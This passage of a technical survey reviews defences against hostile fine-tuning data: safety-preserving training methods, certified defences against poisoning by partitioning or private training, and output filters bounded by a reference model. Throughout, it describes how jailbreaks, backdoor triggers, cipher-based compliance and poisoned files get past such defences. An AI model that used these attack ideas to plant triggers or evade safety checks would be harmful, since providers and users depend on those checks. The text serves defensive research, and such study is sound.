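One explanation is that no small set of weights or directions holds all of a model's safety training. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the weights that mattered most for safety in a Llama-2-7B model and trained the rest on an ordinary task. They then tested the model with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced the average harmfulness score from 53.8 to 34.0, and freezing half reduced it only to 18.4. The researchers also rewrote the weight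 matrices in coordinates chosen using the model's internal states on safety examples. Freezing 10% of the coefficients in those coordinates gave a score of 14.7, so choosing the directions well clearly helps. But the training data was harmless, so the experiment only tests protection against accidental damage.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine a projection with a drift penalty. Their argument starts with one layer of the network, which multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. If fine-tuning changes both, the output before the layer's nonlinear function changes by approximately

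WΔh + ΔWh

Freezing the weights removes only ΔWh, and changes in earlier layers can still alter the input. Keeping the inputs fixed on a set of test prompts removes only WΔh on those prompts. The provider therefore has to control both the weights and the inputs to keep the output stable.

One method constrains both the weights and the activations during fine-tuning. For the weights, it records the inputs X that reach a layer when the reference model refuses harmful prompts, finds the directions in which those inputs hardly vary, and restricts every weight update ΔW to those directions, so that ΔWX ≈ 0. For the activations, it trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many simpler features. It then adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the features linked to refusal drift from their original values on harmful prompts.

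They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews with increasing amounts of harmful data and measured the harmfulness rate.

| Harmful share of the file | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Coupled constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.9% | 23.6% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 72.7% | 26.8% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 48.4% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 60.3% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 62.2% | 30.8% |

Accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 94% throughout, so the customer lost nothing on this task. But the harmfulness rate tripled as the file included more harmful examples, and it reached 68% under Peng and colleagues' method when they raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴. Some services let customers adjust the learning rate, and a provider relying on this defence would have to remove that option.

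The mathematics doesn't fill the gap, because it is an approximation for small changes in a single layer. It bounds how far the layer's output moves but doesn't establish how much movement would turn a refusal into an answer.

### A file with nothing but harmful examples

Tian and colleagues tested their own method, SafeHold (November 2026), on files in which every example was harmful. It combines safety examples with a drift penalty:

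L_task + 0.6 × L_anchor + 1.0 × L_refusal

The provider picks eight harmful prompts in advance. L_anchor measures how far the model diverges from the reference model on the first token of the reply to each prompt, and L_refusal is the ordinary loss on a complete two-sentence refusal. Each update uses one of the customer's examples and all eight of the provider's, so refusals outnumber harmful answers eight to one.

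Five models were fine-tuned with SafeHold for 600 updates on 300 harmful examples, then asked for malicious code. Their average harmfulness rate was 23.1%, compared with 95.1% for plain fine-tuning and 47.4% for Lisa, the best of the five rival defences. The original models had answered 52.0% of these requests, so on average the models trained with SafeHold were less likely to comply than before the attack.

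Protecting only the start of the reply worked much less well. With L_anchor alone, the rate was 71.9%. Adding the loss on just the first refusal token lowered it to 61.7%, while adding it on the whole refusal lowered it to 23.1%. In a separate test, a model with no defence had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal on each of 32 requests. On 22 of them, it began by refusing and then produced harmful content anyway. Kazdan and colleagues' attack had the same pattern.

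The average covers a wide range of rates, from 6.2% for one Llama model to 44.9% for Mistral-7B on the same test, and a customer can often choose the base model. The results also depend heavily on the weight given to L_refusal. For DeepSeek-Coder, the average rate was 34.8% with a weight of 1, but 69.7% with 0.5 and 59.2% with 2.

Utility is harder to judge because these files contained no legitimate task. Tian and colleagues instead tested the models on general programming problems, where the defended models solved 48.4% and the originals solved 42.0%. The undefended models are a poor baseline for usefulness because, oddly, they refused 59% of a set of harmless requests while answering nearly all the harmful ones.

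### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also let the harmful training happen and then try to undo it. Antidote does this by removing the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers. Wang and colleagues found that even adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made harmful answers less common, but that enough noise also destroyed the model's ability to do the customer's task.

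Their method, Panacea, looks for a more selective change. Let g(w) be the loss on the customer's file and h(w) the loss on a separate collection of harmful answers that the provider keeps. A high h means the model is bad at producing such answers. Panacea solves

maximise over w and ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ:  λ(h(w + ε) − h(w)) − g(w)

The training procedure looks for weights w that fit the customer's data and that a small change ε can push away from harmful behaviour. At each step it sets ε = ρ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖, which is a change of length ρ in the direction in which the harmful loss h rises fastest. When training ends, the provider adds the last ε to the weights and serves w + ε.

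On Llama-2-7B, with school mathematics as the task, Panacea reduced the harmfulness rate from 27.5% to 9.9% when 5% of the file was harmful, and from 67.0% to 34.8% when 20% was. Antidote's rate was almost as low, at 35.3%, when 20% of the file was harmful. Panacea's average accuracy was slightly higher than plain fine-tuning's (16.2% against 15.8%), but it was lower on a completely harmless file (15.0% against 16.4%).

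The repair depends on how closely the provider's harmful examples resemble the customer's. In the main experiments, both came from the same collection. With a file that was 10% harmful, Panacea reduced the rate on one standard set of harmful requests from 17.7% under plain fine-tuning to 1.5%. When the customer's harmful examples came from a different collection, it reduced the rate from 84.8% to 41.7%. The new examples did more damage without a defence, but Panacea also removed a much smaller proportion of that damage.

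### The safety–capability theorems

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove four theorems about mixing in safety examples and limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They measure safety as the gap between the model's average loss on a set of safety examples and the lowest possible loss. This gap equals an average divergence, so it can be small even if the model responds very unsafely to a few prompts.

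For mixing, they assume that the model can reproduce the desired answers and that training finds an exact minimum of L_task + λL_safe. If the provider's safety examples match the ones used to measure safety, the bound is

safety gap ≤ 2C/λ

If they don't match, extra terms grow with the difference. C is a limit on how large a log-probability can get. (The paper states this assumption as an upper limit on the log-probability itself, which is trivially true, but the proof needs a limit on its size.)

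The proof covers a hostile file because it doesn't assume that the customer's data is harmless. But C is very large. With a 100,000-token vocabulary, at least one 100-token answer must have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less, so C is at least 1,151. To guarantee a gap of 0.02 nats, λ would have to be about 115,000, whereas Chen and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.9 in their experiments. Smaller values may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

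Their bound on capability is more revealing. It limits how far the model falls short of fitting the customer's data:

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ P_safe(x) × D(safe answers to x ‖ customer's answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both the provider's examples and the customer's. If they have no prompts in common, the gap is zero, and the model learns the customer's data perfectly. This is good for an honest customer, but it also means that if an attacker's harmful requests differ from the provider's, the ideal solution refuses every one of the provider's prompts and gives the attacker exactly the answers in the attacker's file. Real models generalise from one harmful request to another, which is why mixing works as well as it does, but the theorem does not account for this.

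For a limit on weight distance, ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε, the safety result is

safety gap after training ≤ safety gap before + Lε

where L is the most that the safety loss can change per unit of distance near θ₀. This also holds for any file, and it doesn't even require training to find the best solution. But nobody has computed L for a language model. The jump from 8% to 73% that Lu and colleagues saw at a nearly constant distance suggests that any limit loose enough to permit useful training would also permit harm.

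The matching capability result guarantees some progress on the customer's data if the loss is smooth and the limit allows a full gradient step. When the data is hostile, that progress is towards harmful answers.

The experiments support the general pattern. Safety examples that were more like the originals protected the model better, and limiting how far the weights could move held back learning more than mixing in safety examples did. But the experiments measured safety as the loss on Orca, a collection of general instructions, and included no harmful requests or hostile data.

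### Would they survive an adaptive attacker?

None of these experiments included an adaptive attacker. For each method, the table shows the most hostile file in the results above and the closest thing to an adaptive attack. The rows come from different models, tests and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Most hostile file | Harmfulness rate, plain → defended | Closest thing to an adaptive attack |
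|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr | 50% harmful | 82.0% → 62.2% | More harmful data |
| SafeGrad | 25% harmful | 53.8% → 4.2% | More harmful data |
| SBR | 100% harmful | 95.1% → 73.1% | A hidden trigger |
| SafeLoRA | 10% harmful | 43.5% → 44.5% | None |
| Coupled constraints | 50% harmful | 82.0% → 30.8% | A higher learning rate |
| SafeHold | 100% harmful | 95.1% → 23.1% | An entirely harmful file |
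| Antidote | 20% harmful | 67.0% → 35.3% | None |
| Panacea | 20% harmful | 67.0% → 34.8% | Harmful examples from another source |

An entirely harmful file may not be the worst case. Its examples conflict openly with the provider's refusals, and these methods can detect and counteract that conflict. Data that teaches the model to refuse first and answer afterwards, or to comply only in cipher, might conflict with the refusals much less. SafeHold also uses the same eight prompts for every job, taken from the first 30 entries of a public list, so a guarantee would have to hold against a customer who knows the prompts.

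On the five-item checklist, the experiments do best on utility, which most of them measure on the customer's own task. The property they test is a low rate of flagged answers to a fixed list of requests. Their attacker class is customers who add openly harmful examples without adapting to the defence, and the budget is usually about 1,000 examples. They give no failure probability for the requests an attacker would choose. Chen and colleagues' bounds cover a much wider class of attackers, but they apply only to an average, and their constants are either unknown or too large to be useful.

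A limit of 0.02 nats on every prompt would do better on four of the items. It would cover any customer and any file, and wherever the reference model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, the fine-tuned model's chance would be at most 3.6%. But it would fail on utility, because if the reference model did the customer's task correctly 10% of the time, the fine-tuned model could not get above about 16.5%. To leave room for learning, the provider would have to apply the limit only to harmful requests, and would then need a reliable way to recognise them, including any written in a cipher that the customer's file had taught the model.

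## What can be proved when the attacker controls only part of the data?

If most of the training examples come from honest people, a provider can prove that a small number of hostile ones won't change a particular answer, whatever those examples contain. One way is to train many models on separate parts of the data and use their most common answer. Another is to train with enough random noise that no single example has much influence. Researchers have tried both on language models, but neither helps against a customer who supplies all the training data.

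### Splitting the data and voting

The earlier scheme, in which 101 copies of a model vote, is an example of partition aggregation. Each model learns from its own part of the data, called a shard. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method for image classifiers.

Suppose the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. Adding or removing one example alters one shard, so it affects at most one model. At worst, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two. After k changes the margin is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the winner stays ahead if

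V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If 70 of 100 models refuse a request, 20 comply and 10 do something else, the margin is 50 votes and refusal still wins after any 24 changes. A 25th change could produce a tie at 45 votes each.

The proof requires that an example's shard depend only on the example itself. If the provider assigned examples to shards in rotation, one insertion at the top of the file would move every later example into a different shard. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a model's vote could change even when its data hadn't. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each shard and fix the random seed. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different shard. A guarantee against 24 changes therefore covers 24 added examples but only 12 rewritten ones.

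The provider can compute the certificate without clean data. It counts the votes of the models it trained, and if the margin is large enough, every dataset within k changes of the training data would have given the same answer. If the attacker made no more than k changes, the clean dataset is one of these.

The guarantee also covers hidden triggers, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without the poison. A prompt containing a trigger has its own vote count, like any other prompt. A provider that doesn't know the trigger can't count those votes in advance, but it can check the margin when each prompt arrives and withhold the answer if the margin is too small for the guarantee to hold.

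The main drawback is that each model learns from so little data. If a model needs about n examples to learn the task, a dataset of N examples makes only N/n useful shards, and the certificate can't exceed about half that number. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), no defence can improve on partition aggregation by more than a constant factor, provided the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by training several models on each example. The certificate also depends very much on the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 changes when the images were handwritten digits, but against only nine changes when they were small colour photographs.

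### Why text is harder

Voting is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers, because a language model writes a long sequence of tokens instead of giving one label. If the models vote on complete answers, 70 models that refuse may word their refusals in 70 different ways, so that no answer gets more than one vote. If they vote one token at a time, each vote depends on the text so far, so a certificate for the tenth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the third.

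Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on each token, given the text that earlier votes produced. If k changes to the data can't alter the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would without them, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. The whole opening can therefore withstand as many changes as its least secure token can.

The vote margin is enough to certify stability (no token changes). Certifying validity (the output doesn't become one of a list of harmful outputs) requires a different calculation, because an attacker who wants a particular harmful token has to get it more votes than any other token.

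Suppose 50 of 100 models begin their reply with "I", 40 with "Sorry" and 10 with "Sure". The top two are ten votes apart, so the first token is stable against only four changed votes, even though both probably begin a refusal. To make "Sure" win, an attacker would have to move ten votes to it from "I", leaving 40, 40 and 20, and then 14 more from the two leaders, leaving 33, 33 and 34. That takes 24 changed votes, so the output is valid against 23. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, looks for the attack that needs the fewest changed votes in this way, lowering the leading tokens together and giving their votes to the target.

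A longer phrase is tested by giving the models its first part and checking whether an attacker could make the phrase's next token win. This test is strict, since a real attacker would also have to make the models produce the earlier tokens.

The weak point of such a certificate is that it covers only the harmful outputs on a list. For example, a certificate that rules out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach".

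### Certificates for tool calls and chat

Listing the bad outputs is much easier when a model chooses software tools, because the number of valid calls is limited. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights to choose among 150 tools, using 50,000 examples split into 500 shards of 100. They counted every valid call except the correct one as harmful. For the median test request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to induce a harmful call. Rewriting 125 examples might be enough, because each rewrite counts as two changes.

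The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The comparison lacks a model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much sharding reduced accuracy.

One graphics processor also took 150 seconds to answer a request by running all 500 models one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of changes fell to 163.

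A second experiment used direct preference optimisation and 20 shards to train three models on Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Even a unanimous vote then has a margin of only 20, so no vote can certify more than nine changes. The table gives the range across the three models. In a run-off, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| Certified property | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
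|---|---|---|---|
| First token can't change, simple vote | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token can't change, with run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| First token can't become the harmful one | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length of the stable opening, with run-off | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Average length over which the harmful reply stays blocked | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 | 8–9 |

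Eight tokens is about half a sentence. The certificates for harmful replies last longer, but each covers only one specific reply from the dataset.

Against nine changes, Ghitu and Wicker certify that 93% to 99% of the first tokens in a batch of 100 prompts stay valid. This result assumes that the attacker has to spread the same nine changes over the whole batch. But an attacker who wants one dangerous answer can use all nine on a single prompt, so the 26–55% in the table is the relevant figure.

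They also ran attacks, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger would make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. Voting helped in all 24 comparisons. The certificates can't explain this, because 10% of the data is far more than nine examples and would normally reach every shard. This may be because each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so they had less opportunity to learn the trigger.

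### Limiting the influence of each example

The second method comes from research on protecting personal records. A randomised training procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set 𝒮 of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in 𝒮] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in 𝒮]

When ε is small, someone who studies the finished model can learn very little about whether a particular person's record was in the data. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that the same inequality limits poisoning. An attacker who changes k examples moves the dataset k steps away from the clean one, and each step multiplies a probability by at most e^ε. Therefore

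Pr[bad outcome after poisoning] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[bad outcome after clean training]

The bad outcome can be anything that depends on the finished model, such as a harmfulness rate above 5% or a dangerous reply to a secret trigger. With ε = 0.1, 20 hostile examples can make it at most 7.4 times as likely, and 100 can make it at most about 22,000 times as likely. If training on clean data produces the bad outcome once in 10,000 runs, 20 hostile examples can raise its probability to at most 0.074%. For 100 examples, the limit is above 100% and therefore provides no guarantee.

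The usual way to train a neural network privately is to cap the size of each example's gradient and add random noise to every update. This gives a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small extra probability δ on the right-hand side of the definition. After k changes, the extra term grows to

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

When training is differentially private, the bound on the probability of an unsafe model includes a term that grows with the number of poisoned examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this term is about 0.06% for 20 examples but over 200% for 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing against 100 examples, even if training on clean data never produces an unsafe model.

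*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives tighter limits, partly by treating added and removed examples separately. It also corrects an earlier analysis that didn't account for how a group's influence on each update grows with the group's size. The same framework covers attackers who alter both the training data and the input at test time. But the experiments used only small image datasets, and the defender has to train many models to estimate how often clean training would go wrong.

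In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tried private training on a 3-billion-weight Llama model that labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training examples so that a trigger word would make the model give the label the attacker chose. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
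|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on normal sentences fell from about 96% to 94% with ε = 8, and to between 88% and 90% with ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues note that the protection fades as the number of poisoned examples grows, as one would expect from the theorem. But the theorem doesn't prove even the best result in the table, because with ε = 1 and 67 examples the factor e^(kε) is about 10²⁹. With ε = 8 the factor is vastly larger, yet the measured protection was almost as good. Private training may well be a useful defence against this kind of attack, but the evidence here is experimental, and another attack with the same 67 examples might do better.

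### Do the certificates cover realistic attacks?

An attacker doesn't need many more poisoned examples when the dataset gets bigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and tried to make them output gibberish when they saw a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

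Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The trigger worked more than 80% of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimate that the number needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so it barely grows at all. (It does depend on the learning rate. Reducing that by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.)

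A certificate covering a fixed percentage of the data would therefore become more useful as datasets grew, and partition aggregation can come close to providing one. With shards of 100 examples, its certificates can cover up to 249 changes to a dataset of 50,000 examples and up to 2,499 changes to one of 500,000, but the larger dataset would require 5,000 models to vote on every token.

The 249 changes certified for tool calls are more than the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the nine changes certified for chat are far fewer. The comparison is rough because the models and behaviours differ. It may also understate the protection from partition aggregation, because the proof assumes that one hostile example can completely control a shard's model. If an attacker needed ten examples per shard, changing 25 votes would take 250 examples. The provider can't count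 on that, though, because a cleverer attack might need fewer.

Private training gives a weaker guarantee against a realistic number of hostile examples. With ε = 0.1, 90 hostile examples could multiply the chance of a bad model by up to about 8,100. To guarantee that this chance stays below 1%, the provider would have to know that clean training produces a bad model less than once in 810,000 runs. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 2.4 million training runs without a failure. The Llama experiment used values of ε much less strict than 0.1.

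An attacker might also supply far more than 90 examples. A contractor who supplies 5% of a 50,000-example dataset controls 2,500. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues argue in *Defense via Consensus* (2026) that counting examples is the wrong way to describe this threat, because a hostile supplier can corrupt everything it sends. If the provider knows where each example came from, it can put each supplier's data in a separate shard, and k then counts suppliers instead of examples. With 20 suppliers and a unanimous vote, nine hostile suppliers couldn't change the answer. This works only if one attacker can't pose as several suppliers, and if each supplier's data is good enough to train a useful model.

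Narang and colleagues train a separate model on each supplier's data, use what those models agree on to write new training responses, and train a single model on the result, so the provider has only one model to run. In their experiments, this method kept skills common to the suppliers' data and suppressed unwanted behaviour, including preferences passed on through lists of numbers. But they don't prove a certificate for the final model, and they assume that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one harmful behaviour.

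A provider can also try to remove the poison's effects with further training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples of German questions with English answers, and this cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. But they knew which behaviour they were trying to correct, and a provider usually wouldn't.

### When the customer writes the whole file

Partition aggregation can make things worse when every example is hostile. Suppose 100 models are trained on separate parts of a customer's file, and 98 comply with a harmful request while two refuse. The margin is 96, so the harmful answer is certified against any 47 changes to the file, including changes meant to fix it.

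The provider could train additional models on shards of its own trusted data and let them outvote the models trained on the customer's data. But they would also outvote an honest customer's models on anything new in that customer's data, such as the names of the company's products.

Private training has the same problem. If a customer uploads 1,000 hostile examples, the natural comparison is with a model trained on none of them, so k is 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 10⁴³. Setting ε to about 0.0007 would reduce the factor to 2, which would guarantee that no file of that size could make any harmful outcome more than twice as likely as it was without the customer's data.

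But like a strict limit on drift, it would also restrict how much honest customers could improve the model. Training on 1,000 honest examples could raise the chance of a right answer from 10% to at most 20%.

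## Can outputs be bounded whatever the model was trained on?

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer usually runs it too, so it controls which answers reach users. It could assume the fine-tuned weights are compromised and enforce safety in the serving system, the software that runs the model and returns its answers. If the provider limits how far the answers can depart from the reference model's, it can prove a guarantee that holds for every training file, but the model loses much of its usefulness. Separate classifiers that check prompts and answers reduce usefulness far less, but the evidence that they work comes from tests rather than proof.

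### A limit on every answer

Let P_ref(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and let P_served(y | x) be the probability that a user of the fine-tuned service receives that answer. The provider enforces one rule for every prompt and every answer:

P_served(y | x) ≤ 2^k × P_ref(y | x)

The number k is a budget in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio that the provider allows. Now take any set H of harmful answers to x and add up both sides over that set:

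P_served(H | x) ≤ 2^k × P_ref(H | x)

This proof makes no assumptions about the training data, so it holds for any file, any reward and any number of gradient steps. Nobody has to list the answers in H, because the inequality holds for every set of answers. H can include text in a cipher that nobody at the company can read. If the reference model would almost never write that text, the fine-tuned service can't write it often.

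Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proved this bound for a different purpose. Their trusted model never saw a particular book or picture in training, and the bound limits how often the served model can reproduce that work.

The table shows the highest rate of harmful answers that the bound allows on a single prompt.

| Reference model's rate of harmful answers | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
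|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0032% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.32% | 10.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 32% | No limit |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | No limit | No limit |

With k = 5, the allowed ratio is 32, so the bound gives no protection on any prompt where the reference model fails more than once in 32 tries. Attackers will look for those prompts. But the same prompts would also work on the reference model after repeated tries, so a hostile training file can reduce the tries an attacker needs by a factor of at most about 32.

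The bound applies to each answer separately, so the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.32% chance of producing a harmful answer, 200 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one. Risk can also build up across different prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can satisfy Vyas and colleagues' definition and still let users copy protected text word for word, because the definition doesn't limit what someone can assemble from many prompts.

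### Enforcing the limit on a hostile model

The provider can enforce the rule by drawing an answer y from the fine-tuned model and keeping it with probability

min(1, 2^k × P_ref(y | x) / P_tuned(y | x))

If the provider rejects the answer, it sends a standard refusal. The provider can calculate the answer's probability under both the fine-tuned model and the reference model because it has both sets of weights. Suppose the fine-tuned model always gives the same harmful answer to some prompt, and the reference model gives that answer once in a million times. With k = 5, the provider keeps the answer 0.0032% of the time.

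What happens after a rejection matters a great deal. Vyas and colleagues' algorithms keep drawing until they accept something. If they accept a fraction ν of the draws, the effective budget rises from k to

k + log₂(1/ν)

That adds one bit to the budget if half the draws fail, which is reasonable for a model that has merely memorised a few books. But the hostile model in the example always gives the same answer. If the provider kept drawing, it would reject that answer about 31,000 times on average and then send it. The effective budget would grow to about 20 bits, enough to raise a one-in-a-million probability to certainty. So a provider facing hostile customers has to limit the number of draws. With at most four draws, the bound is 4 × 2^k, which adds two bits to the budget.

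### What the budget costs an honest customer

Like a strict limit on drift, this bound also restricts honest customers. If the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a budget of five bits caps that rate at 32%. This might be acceptable when the task is to pick one of a few labels, since the reference model will already give the right label a fair chance. It won't work when the answer is the name of a new product that wasn't in the reference model's training data. The customer could put the name in the prompt, where both models can use it, but then there is less reason to fine-tune.

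Long answers use up the budget quickly. If the fine-tuned model makes every token of a reply twice as likely as the reference model does, a 200-token reply uses 200 bits. Fine-tuning for a house style could easily do this, since the customer is paying for a consistent difference. Even models trained in the same way on similar data differ too much. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of one dataset and combined each pair. For the larger pair, the bound averaged 0.23 bits per token, which would be about 46 bits over 200 tokens.

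Budgets of that size can still protect copyright, because a trusted model is so unlikely to reproduce a long work by chance. In an experiment with small pictures, Vyas and colleagues had an effective budget of about 501 bits. They estimated the trusted model's chance of producing any particular picture at around 2^−7680, which is negligible even when multiplied by 2^501. Harmful answers can be far more likely by chance, because they don't have to match one exact text. If the trusted model gives some harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries, a budget of 13.3 bits is enough to make harm certain.

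*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical version for copyright. At each token, the method mixes the predictions of a powerful but risky model with those of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. It favours the small model when the two disagree strongly, and it saves any unused budget for later tokens. One test combined a 70-billion-weight Llama model with a trusted model of 1.8 billion weights. At a setting that removed at least 75% of the measured difference in copying between the two models, 53% of the factual claims in the system's biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the trusted model alone. The system took about 1.1 times as long to run as the large model.

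That is a good result, but we can learn little from it about harmful requests. The smallest budget He and colleagues tried was 0.1 per token for up to 200 tokens, or at least 20 bits in total. Their main version also limits only the average divergence over possible answers, which is weaker than limiting the divergence of every answer. A version they tested with the stricter limit wrote more fluently but got more facts wrong. The extra computation would also be greater for a fine-tuning provider, whose reference model is normally as large as the fine-tuned one.

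### A trusted model that never sees the prompt

The comparison fails when a clever prompt makes the reference model misbehave as well. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this by comparing the answer with a small "guide" model that doesn't see the prompt at all. The guide learns only from text on the permitted subject, such as medicine. The system accepts an answer of N tokens if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's. After at most T draws,

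P_served(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

where G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer. The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so no prompt can raise it.

They tested this on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million weights. Without the defence, the main model scored 73.4% on a standard medical test. When they required every off-topic answer in their test collection to have a probability below 1 in 100,000, the score fell to 66.7%. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7%.

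These certificates cover individual answers, but an attacker could succeed with any of a huge number of harmful ones. If a million wordings each had a probability bound of 1 in 100,000, their combined bound would exceed 1 and be useless. The guide also checks only whether an answer sounds like the subject it was trained on. Emde and colleagues point out that "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax returns, so a guide trained on tax advice might also accept it when the question is how often to shower.

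The guide also needs trustworthy training data, which is a problem when the customer is hostile. A provider that already has clean medical text can use it to train a guide for medical customers. But if the guide has to learn the subject from the customer's own file, the attacker controls the guide too.

### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the single trusted model with a group in which some members may be hostile. There are n models, at least s of them are safe, and nobody needs to know which. To answer a prompt, the system does the following:

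1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the n models would give y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all n.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If the models give an answer probabilities of 8%, 10% and 12%, the system accepts it 90% of the time, which is the average of the two lowest probabilities (9%) divided by the average of all three (10%). If one model gives an answer a probability of 50% and the other two give it 0.1%, the system accepts it only 0.6% of the time.

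In a single round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all n probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't be more than the average for the safe models. Adding this up over all harmful answers and over R rounds gives the theorem:

P_served(harm) ≤ R × average harm rate of the s safest models

If each safe model gives a harmful answer to the prompt 1 time in 10,000 and R is 4, the limit is 4 times in 10,000, whatever the hostile model does.

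However, the system may often fail to answer. Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to each answer. The chance of getting no answer after R rounds is exactly (1 − Z)^R. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, Kalai and colleagues prove that this chance is at most 0.9^R, which is 66% after four rounds. Getting this limit below 10% takes 22 rounds, which also raises the limit on harm to 22 times the safe models' average.

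For long text the overlap may be far smaller than 0.2, because two good models will rarely give high probability to the same 500-word text. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They suggest asking for short or tightly specified answers, or having large models give hints to a small trusted model that writes the final text.

The main experiment used pictures. One of three image sources invisibly hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures, and a decoder recovered the number every time. Consensus sampling returned none of these pictures for 30 prompts. It failed to answer 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and none with R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The hostile source was also easy to detect because it gave its own picture a probability of one. A source that spread its probability more widely would be harder to detect,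 although the theorem would still hold.

This approach works better when many suppliers contribute data than when one customer provides all of it. If a provider trains a separate model on each supplier's data, a supplier can't introduce a hidden trigger unless enough of the other models respond to it too. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because the same one often works on many models. But when a single customer writes the whole file, every model trained on it may be compromised. The provider could combine the customer's model with the reference model and set s = 1. In each round, the chance that a given answer gets through is then the smaller of the probabilities the two models assign to it. This is the likelihood-ratio bound again, with R in place of 2^k, and it brings the same loss of usefulness.

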